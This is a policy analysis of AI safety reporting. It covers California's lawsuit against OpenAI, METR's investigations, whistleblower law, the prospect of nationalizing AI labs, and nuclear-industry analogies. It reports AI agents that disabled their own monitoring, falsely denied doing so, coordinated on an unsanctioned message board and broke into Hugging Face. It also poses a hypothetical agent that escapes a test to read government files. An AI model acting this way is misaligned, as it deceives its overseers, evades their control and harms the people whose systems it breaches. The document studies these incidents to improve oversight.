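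Bonta sued under California's general law against unfair business practices and its public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and said OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's detailed technical reports, the independent reports and the disclosure framework.

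The complaint rests partly on what OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta cited its report that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research paper finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Anthropic had described this risk to investors in its stock market filing. Other companies may conclude from the case that they should say less. But the main charge is that OpenAI misled people, and that charge would be much harder to bring against a company that had published all 80 incidents. The industry's response probably depends on how the court treats the disclosures.

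The report about disabled monitoring also shows how little outsiders can learn from SB 53. One of the agents falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That resembles the law's category of models deceiving their developers more closely than the Hugging Face break-in does. OpenAI thought the behavior might have been harmless over-persistence, so it could reasonably have decided that the incident didn't qualify. The public can't find out whether the state received a report, because the reports are confidential.

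Published safety commitments are easier to check. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control, a possible violation of SB 53 (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make that accusation only because the law had required OpenAI to put its commitments in writing.

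### Outsiders who got to see more

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to the agents' own records for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would want to know which motive was the main one, and Hugging Face could hardly have worked that out from its own server logs.

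METR, an outside group, examined OpenAI's incident within about a month, while foreign experts took six years to correct their first account of the Chernobyl accident. But OpenAI had no legal duty to give METR access, and another company could refuse or show an investigator only the records that suit it.

METR's second report, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 20 October. Anthropic's report had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling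 out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since a detailed account of what a monitoring system misses would help anyone trying to evade it. But the omission made the company look better, as Macmillan's shortened account of the Windscale fire did for the British government, and it could leave readers too optimistic even if every sentence in the public report was accurate.

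Unlike in the Windscale case, Anthropic let an outsider read the fuller version and publish a verdict on it, including the unflattering parts. INPO's visiting teams also see what the public can't, but they never publish the grades they give. METR's arrangement is more useful to the public, though it works only as long as companies keep inviting reviewers who might embarrass them. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors and, with each new model, to say how far those assessors were involved, but it doesn't require reviews like METR's.

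### Staff who spoke out

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

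It's hard to imagine a serving manager at Windscale or Mayak publicly estimating the odds that the program would kill everyone, as Hubinger did while employed at an AI company. AI companies are unusually open in that respect, but such statements have mostly been opinions about the future. Someone at Hamaoka who knew that colleagues were using earthquake data selectively had a specific fact to report, and specific facts about an employer are what confidentiality agreements cover.

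SB 53, California's AI law, gives whistleblowers fairly narrow protection. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group. Everyone else must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 protects employees who qualify when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, but not when they talk to a journalist.

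Within those limits, the law is quite strong. Large companies must offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates on their response to the person who complained, and pass complaints to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An anonymous channel like this might have carried the warnings at Chubu Electric past the managers who dismissed them.

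The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff in October to quit (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). Resignations get attention, but they also remove the people most likely to recognize and report an incident, and former employees can't say what happened after they left.

### Models that nobody outside can see

The public learns much of what it knows about a model when the company releases it. SB 53 requires a safety report when a developer deploys a model, and it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use. The European duties also depend on putting a model on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish a report on it, but in California it must give the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using the model internally.

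Companies sometimes explain why they have held a model back. When OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Customers would have noticed the absence of that model because its release was already planned, but outsiders would not know if a company held back a model they had never heard of.

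On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is true for the kind of accident OpenAI had in 2026, when agents that were experimental models in a test attacked Hugging Face.

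Keeping the most dangerous models in-house may well be the cautious choice, but the public would then have the least information about the models most likely to cause a disaster. In California, the main legal safeguard would be confidential quarterly summaries, and the state's ability to check them would be limited by how well its emergency office understands AI.

### What Washington sees, and what it tells

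The federal government probably knows more than the public about new models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which federal officials could get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the system has worked more like licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

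A company that has watched a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will find it hard to treat a federal request as optional. That gives officials leverage over developers, much as the NRC's power to close a plant made utilities listen to INPO. This could considerably improve overseer transparency, because companies have a strong reason to let testers in. However, the NRC must publish its rules before they take effect and let a utility publicly challenge the loss of its license, while a voluntary framework does not place these obligations on the testers.

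In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell what the government asks companies to hand over, what its tests cover, or what result would lead officials to delay a release. DOE similarly kept its rewritten reactor rules from the public, but posted them about a month after NPR revealed their existence. Reporters already know the AI testing framework exists, but asking for it hasn't been enough to get it released.

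## How secrecy and state control would change safety reporting in a nationalized AI program

The U.S. government can already examine new AI models before release without owning the companies that build them. Several proposals since 2024 would expand its role, with very different amounts of secrecy.

### From contracts to confiscation

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization begins more often with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls, and only rarely with a seizure. Contracts have already led to one dispute, in which Anthropic let government agencies use its Claude models in classified systems but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected, and The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who decides which uses are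 acceptable.

Classified contracts can make safety reporting less open even when a company stays private. If a model misbehaves inside a classified system, the company's staff can't publicly describe what happened, and California's reporting law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Regulation might make private companies more open. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

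Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that on 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill for a one-time transfer of half the stock of the largest AI firms to a public fund, which would have voting rights and board seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5 percent government stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Adam Thierer's R Street Institute article cites reports of preliminary talks between officials and both OpenAI and Anthropic, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that there had been none with Anthropic.

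Board seats could let directors representing the public see safety complaints, because California requires the largest AI companies to pass anonymous ones to their directors every quarter. But directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, and a government that profits when the share price rises has a new reason to want bad news kept quiet. The Japanese government's majority stake in TEPCO didn't stop the company from withholding news of contaminated water.

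Under the Schneier and Sanders plan for a failed OpenAI or Anthropic, Congress would fund and oversee the research as it does at the national laboratories, and local or regional public bodies would run the computers like water and power utilities. The comparison doesn't show how open the research would be, because the national laboratories include both Fermilab, which studies particle physics, and Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons.

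In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues for full state ownership of the AI companies, with no compensation for their owners. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the act may allow the president to control the supply of computing power and compel companies to accept government contracts, although whether this would be feasible without Congress or the courts is contested. Ackerman complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs." A defense law is poorly suited to fixing that, because it would justify the takeover on grounds of national defense, which officials also use to justify classifying information.

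The most secretive proposal is a crash program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would have such a project by 2027 or 2028 and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

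*Soft Nationalization* argues that a single consolidated project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, since the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. That is probably right about taking over the whole industry, but a secret program alongside the private companies would be much easier to set up.

### The opposing case, and doing it in public

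Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues mainly that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, whereas trial and error in a competitive market shows which ones work. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power that he thinks is already under way.

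Competition also makes safety information easier to check, because several companies now build similar models and an outsider can ask whether one company's problem appears at the others. If the government employed everyone who builds frontier models, few qualified people would be left to check its claims. Macmillan faced this problem in 1957, when nearly all the experts who could investigate the Windscale fire worked for the operator in some way.

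*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates a US national project as high risk for loss of control over AI, for war and for locking in an authoritarian regime, but low risk for misuse, since fewer people would get hold of the models. It rates today's lightly regulated industry just as high for loss of control. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI and so favors neither private labs nor a state one. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that state ownership would mostly help by keeping models away from terrorists. That requires guarding information, but preventing loss of control depends heavily on sharing it.

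In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose copying the Apollo moon program rather than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. Chessen and Martell think a secret program would make the public more suspicious of AI, and that people only adopt technology they trust.

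The case for openness is good, but Apollo's managers also withheld bad news. In January 1967 a capsule fire killed three astronauts during a ground rehearsal. At a Senate hearing the next month, Walter Mondale asked about a harsh NASA review of the company that built the capsule. NASA hadn't told Congress about the review, and its administrator, James Webb, seemed not to know of it. The review became public within months because everyone knew the program existed and whom to ask. Villagers near the plutonium plants at Mayak in the Soviet Union and Hanford in the United States didn't have that knowledge.

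### Could the government classify AI research?

Nationalization would let the government classify AI safety information that it mostly cannot classify now. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most research at private labs. Officials could classify anything a nationalized lab wrote if they judged that releasing it could harm national security.

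The same order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to avoid embarrassment, but the people applying this rule are often the ones who might be embarrassed.

The government would find it much harder to classify research that stays in private hands. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms and research, though not a model's weights. A ban on publishing research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The best precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, because courts are reluctant to let agencies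 claim major new powers under old laws.

Courts have hardly tested that precedent. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after the same information appeared elsewhere. Secrecy about AI methods might fail even faster. Chessen and Martell point out that the key techniques have been spreading worldwide since 2017, and Chinese developers are only months behind.

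### Compartments, careers and publications

The Manhattan Project shows how compartmentalizing information can make work less safe. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium made a bomb, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction when mixed with water. A visiting physicist saw how the plant stored uranium solution and realized it could cause a deadly accident. Feynman went to explain the danger to the staff. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to insist that the laboratory couldn't vouch for the plant unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. The army agreed, and engineers changed the plant.

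A state AI program could easily repeat this. Suppose one team discovers that a model switches off its monitoring when a task runs long. The team building agents from that model needs to know, but whoever controls the compartment may consider a description of the weakness too sensitive to share.

A single owner could in principle order every team to read the same report, but only if the program gave safety staff access to all its compartments. Naval Reactors comes close to doing this, but the Soviet ministries did not, although they also had a single owner.

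Today, safety knowledge also spreads when staff change jobs or publish. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so many of the foreign researchers at American labs couldn't join a classified project. Researchers who did join would probably need official approval for anything they wrote about their work, even after they left. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced such a duty against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. Snepp had to hand over the profits, although the government didn't claim that the book contained any secrets. A researcher who resigned from a classified AI program could still say in public that it frightened them, but they probably couldn't explain the reasons.

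Schneier and Sanders want a nationalized AI program to set salaries in line with the civil service, and they accept that some staff would leave. Rickover's program kept experts for decades on government pay, but any labs that stayed private would offer the best AI researchers more.

### Whistleblowers with clearances

Employees with security clearances risk prison if they give classified information to a journalist, so lawful channels for reporting safety concerns matter more to them than to staff at a private lab.

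Channels for taking secret concerns to Congress exist, but they are slow and depend on officials to pass the concerns on. Under a 1998 law, someone in an intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held on to a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for several weeks after the inspector general found it credible and urgent. Congress received it after the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

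A separate law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that wording fits AI poorly because experts disagree about how likely and how near the dangers are. A researcher who thinks a training method has a 2 percent chance of producing an uncontrollable model may be right to speak up, but would struggle to call the danger specific. Hastings-Woodhouse favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The existing law also excludes contractors of intelligence agencies, where an AI program could easily end up.

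Cleared staff also have weaker protection from retaliation through their clearances. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a federal appeals board couldn't review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny a laborer a clearance, and courts have generally stayed out of such decisions since. Someone who loses a clearance can't do classified work anywhere, so a hostile manager could retaliate by having it revoked instead of firing them.

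### What outsiders could still find out

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover private labs, but it would cover a nationalized one. That would be a real gain for unclassified records such as injury reports, budgets and routine audits. But the act exempts classified records, trade secrets, internal deliberations and anything another law protects from disclosure. An agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. If a company ran the lab under contract, papers in the company's own files might not count as government records. A requester can sue, as the retired captain James Bryant did for papers on the submarine *Thresher*, but the *Thresher* had sunk 56 years earlier.

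METR, an outside evaluator, was able to examine OpenAI's agents because the company gave it access, and it published what it found. In a classified program, its staff would need clearances, a government sponsor and permission to publish. The government could give evaluators better access than any company does now, since it could order every team to cooperate, and that might make METR's judgments more accurate. But the public would probably hear less about those judgments, and evaluators would have a reason to soften their criticism if the government could exclude them at will.

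### States and courts

In the United States, state laws would mostly not apply inside a nationalized AI laboratory. The Constitution bars a state from regulating a federal agency unless Congress clearly allows it. Private contractors are less protected from state law, but a state can't single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for sick workers employed by federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law applied only to those contractors.

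A state attorney general couldn't sue a federal laboratory under consumer law the way California sued OpenAI, so the public would lose that way of learning about unpublished incidents. A company running the lab would also have some protection, because a contractor that builds to government specifications can often avoid liability for the design.

Even if a lawsuit got past these obstacles, the court might never see the evidence. In 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. Three widows of civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force in 1953, though no judge had read the report. The daughter of one of the dead engineers found it online in 2000, long after the Air Force had declassified it. The report described poor maintenance and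 said almost nothing about the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, accepting that the Air Force might have been honestly worried about revealing details of the plane itself. That may be true, but the government still used secrecy to withhold a safety report from the widows, who had the strongest claim to see it.

### Inspectors general and Congress

Federal departments have inspectors general, who can demand documents, issue subpoenas and take confidential complaints, while private labs have nothing with comparable powers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Department's inspector general must report to Congress twice a year and that the reports become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. The Government Accountability Office could also audit the program.

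The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry into especially sensitive matters but must tell Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including those at the defense and energy departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

Congress would control the budget of a nationalized program, a power it doesn't have over private labs. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats demanded explanations from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings after the companies' AI agents tried to break into outside services, according to InternetUA. As members of the minority party, they could do little more than ask. If the program were federal, they could also offer amendments to its budget and ask the GAO to investigate.

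A secret budget weakens Congress's power to oversee a program. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, started asking about large secret plants in Washington State and Tennessee. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, after he had become president. Modern law requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about its most restricted programs, but it can limit the details of some to each committee's senior members. Those members can't easily consult outside experts about what they hear, and few could judge a dispute about AI training on their own.

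### One break-in, four arrangements

Suppose an AI agent, during a test, finds a leaked password on the internet and uses it to read files at a state unemployment office. It wasn't supposed to leave the test. Nobody is hurt, and the office doesn't notice. Two weeks later, the operator's monitoring system flags the break-in. The times in this table start from that moment and are estimates based on how comparable operators have behaved.

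| Who learns | Private lab in 2026 | DOE-style project that regulates itself | Navy-style program | State project with an independent regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other teams | Own staff in days; rival labs when the public does | Days to months, if cleared for it | Days | Days |
| Overseer | California probably gets no report | The department, in hours; an advisory board, if allowed | The director, in days; probably nobody outside | A cleared inspector, in hours |
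| Unemployment office | When the company chooses to tell it | When the department chooses to tell it | When the director chooses to tell it | Within three days |
| Public | Days to months | About two months through an advisory board, or decades | After a leak or an official announcement | A summary within 60 days |

California's law wouldn't clearly require the private lab to report the case, since nobody was hurt, but a company like OpenAI might still publish it within weeks. The unemployment office could be the last to find out. State laws generally require whoever holds personal data to warn people after a breach, so the office would have to warn the claimants whose files the agent had read, but it couldn't do so until somebody told it about the breach.

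In the DOE-style project, the company running the lab would tell the department on the first day, and the department would decide everything else. It might well do the right thing, but it would also have written the testing rules, approved the test and set the schedule, so an honest account of the break-in would include the department's own mistakes. An advisory board with staff at the site could publish a short description in about two months, as the Safety Board did after two near accidents at the New Mexico waste dump. If the department excluded the board, the wait could be much longer, as it was for Hanford's neighbors, who didn't hear about the Green Run for 36 years.

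An AI program run like the Navy's reactor program would probably be the best at preventing repeat incidents. Staff would report even a model's failed attempt to escape its test environment, engineers at headquarters would review the fix, and other teams would check for the same weakness. Outsiders would depend on the director's judgment about what to disclose. Naval Reactors announced the exam cheating in Charleston within days, so quick disclosure is possible, but its policy on telling states about events depends partly on whether the public is already asking.

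The last column describes an arrangement that the United States has never had for secret work on this scale, so its deadlines are a proposal rather than a forecast. But the arrangement is plausible. Britain's civil nuclear inspectors license the Aldermaston nuclear weapons factory. They prosecuted the company that ran it over an electrical accident, and in 2018 a court fined the company £1 million. The government took the company back into state ownership in 2021, and the site kept its licence and its inspectors.

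If an AI agent broke into a foreign health service, a private company running it would face foreign regulators and customers. A government would also have to consider its relations with an ally, or the risk that an adversary would call the break-in an attack. A state program would therefore have a stronger reason than a company to stay silent, and it could classify the incident. An independent regulator might not solve this problem, because a president could order it to keep quiet for diplomatic reasons.

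### Testing a safer design against the record

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized government AI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. Several of her proposals address failures at nuclear plants.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model shows one of a listed set of capabilities, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in efficiency) grows by a set multiple. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, a rule based on doublings would produce four reports, while one based on sixfold growth would produce one. At the time she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework used doublings and Google DeepMind's used sixfold growth.

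These triggers mostly concern what a model can do, while precursors often involve something going wrong. The break-in at the unemployment office might involve an approved agent using skills that everyone knew it had, so reporting it could wait until the next quarterly report. The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 revealed no new capability either. A state project would also need something like the NRC's list of reportable events, with deadlines in hours, and the list should include failed attempts.

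She also suggests copying CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence messages, which in its first year cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That would help in an emergency, but slow delivery was seldom the main problem in the nuclear cases. The KGB told Moscow about the burst fuel channel at Chernobyl within a day in 1982, and in 1986 the Energy Ministry promptly but wrongly told the Politburo that the fire was out.

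Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel modeled on one at the NRC, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reach a decision that the employee can appeal. Such a panel would have suited the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, whose warning stalled when a colleague didn't answer a question. It would need a deadline, because a panel can also fail to answer. A representative could speak for the employee to keep their name secret, but in a small team, colleagues can often tell who knows enough to raise a point. The government's Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers people who use such channels.

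Any member of staff could also halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and the person who gave it would have to justify it within about an hour. Prolonging the pause would require more senior approval. Monju illustrates the need for this power, because the duty director there lacked the authority to stop the reactor while sodium burned. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the power and suggests letting staff request a pause instead, but she thinks this might be too slow if a model improved itself within hours.

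Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts that would have to approve each major step, including a large new training run, the first internal use of a model and any expansion of its access to outside systems. She takes its membership rules partly from the Safety Board but would give the new board binding powers through an act of Congress. This would largely solve the Safety Board's problem with access, which is that it can only complain when DOE refuses to hand over documents. The new board could decline to vote until it had read the documents.

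The president would still appoint the members, and the Safety Board lost its quorum in 2025 because nobody filled its seats. A state project would need a rule on whether work could continue without a quorum. If work had to stop, the president would have a strong reason to nominate people quickly. If it could continue, a president who disliked the board could leave it empty. Requiring work to stop is safer, although Congress might waive that rule during a race with China.

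For internal audit, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. An auditor's power to publish is limited, however, if the audited organization decides what is secret. The Afghanistan office published blunt reports for years, but in early 2015 the military command in Kabul classified data on Afghan forces that the office had long published. The command reversed most of the decision only after public criticism.

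Her features would mostly improve internal and overseer transparency, and they ask little for the public. The historical record suggests three additions:

1. The project should have a fixed deadline for telling anyone whose systems or people it has harmed, including foreigners.
2. It should publish a summary of every reported incident by default, with the regulator deciding what to cut.
3. Safety staff should have access to every compartment, so that a warning about one model reaches everyone who uses it.

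All three would cost something. Summaries would give rivals some hints, and one person with access to everything is a tempting target for spies.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is useful for studying how organizations handle bad news, but AI differs from reactors in ways that affect the conclusions.

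Prompt internal sharing of safety reports is more valuable in AI than in nuclear power. Power reactors run for decades, so a report about a valve is still useful to other plants with the same valve even if it takes 60 days to reach them. Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose most of their value within months, when newer ones appear. A lesson about one model may be useless by the time a slow reporting system delivers it. The short life of models also weakens the case for long secrecy. The government usually waits 25 years before reviewing old secrets for release, which would be far too long for AI, since rivals would usually have caught up by then.

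Accidents in a secret state AI program could be harder to detect than nuclear accidents. Fallout made Chernobyl and Windscale hard to hide, but an AI agent's break-in leaves traces mainly in the operator's and victim's records. Hugging Face investigated its own logs, but a poorly staffed state office might never check its records. A secret program would also lack the many customers who notice when a public model behaves strangely.

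Safety information about AI is also harder to separate from dangerous information. An engineer can publicly explain a stuck reactor valve without helping anyone build a bomb, but a detailed account of how an AI agent got past its monitors may help someone else's agent do the same until engineers fix the weakness. That risk justifies a short delay in publishing the details, but not hiding the incident itself.

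OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's safety monitoring. Reactors don't interfere with their own instruments, but nuclear regulators still worry that plant staff might falsify the logs. An AI regulator would have to worry that either the staff or the model might do so, and would need its own copy of the records, kept where neither could change them.
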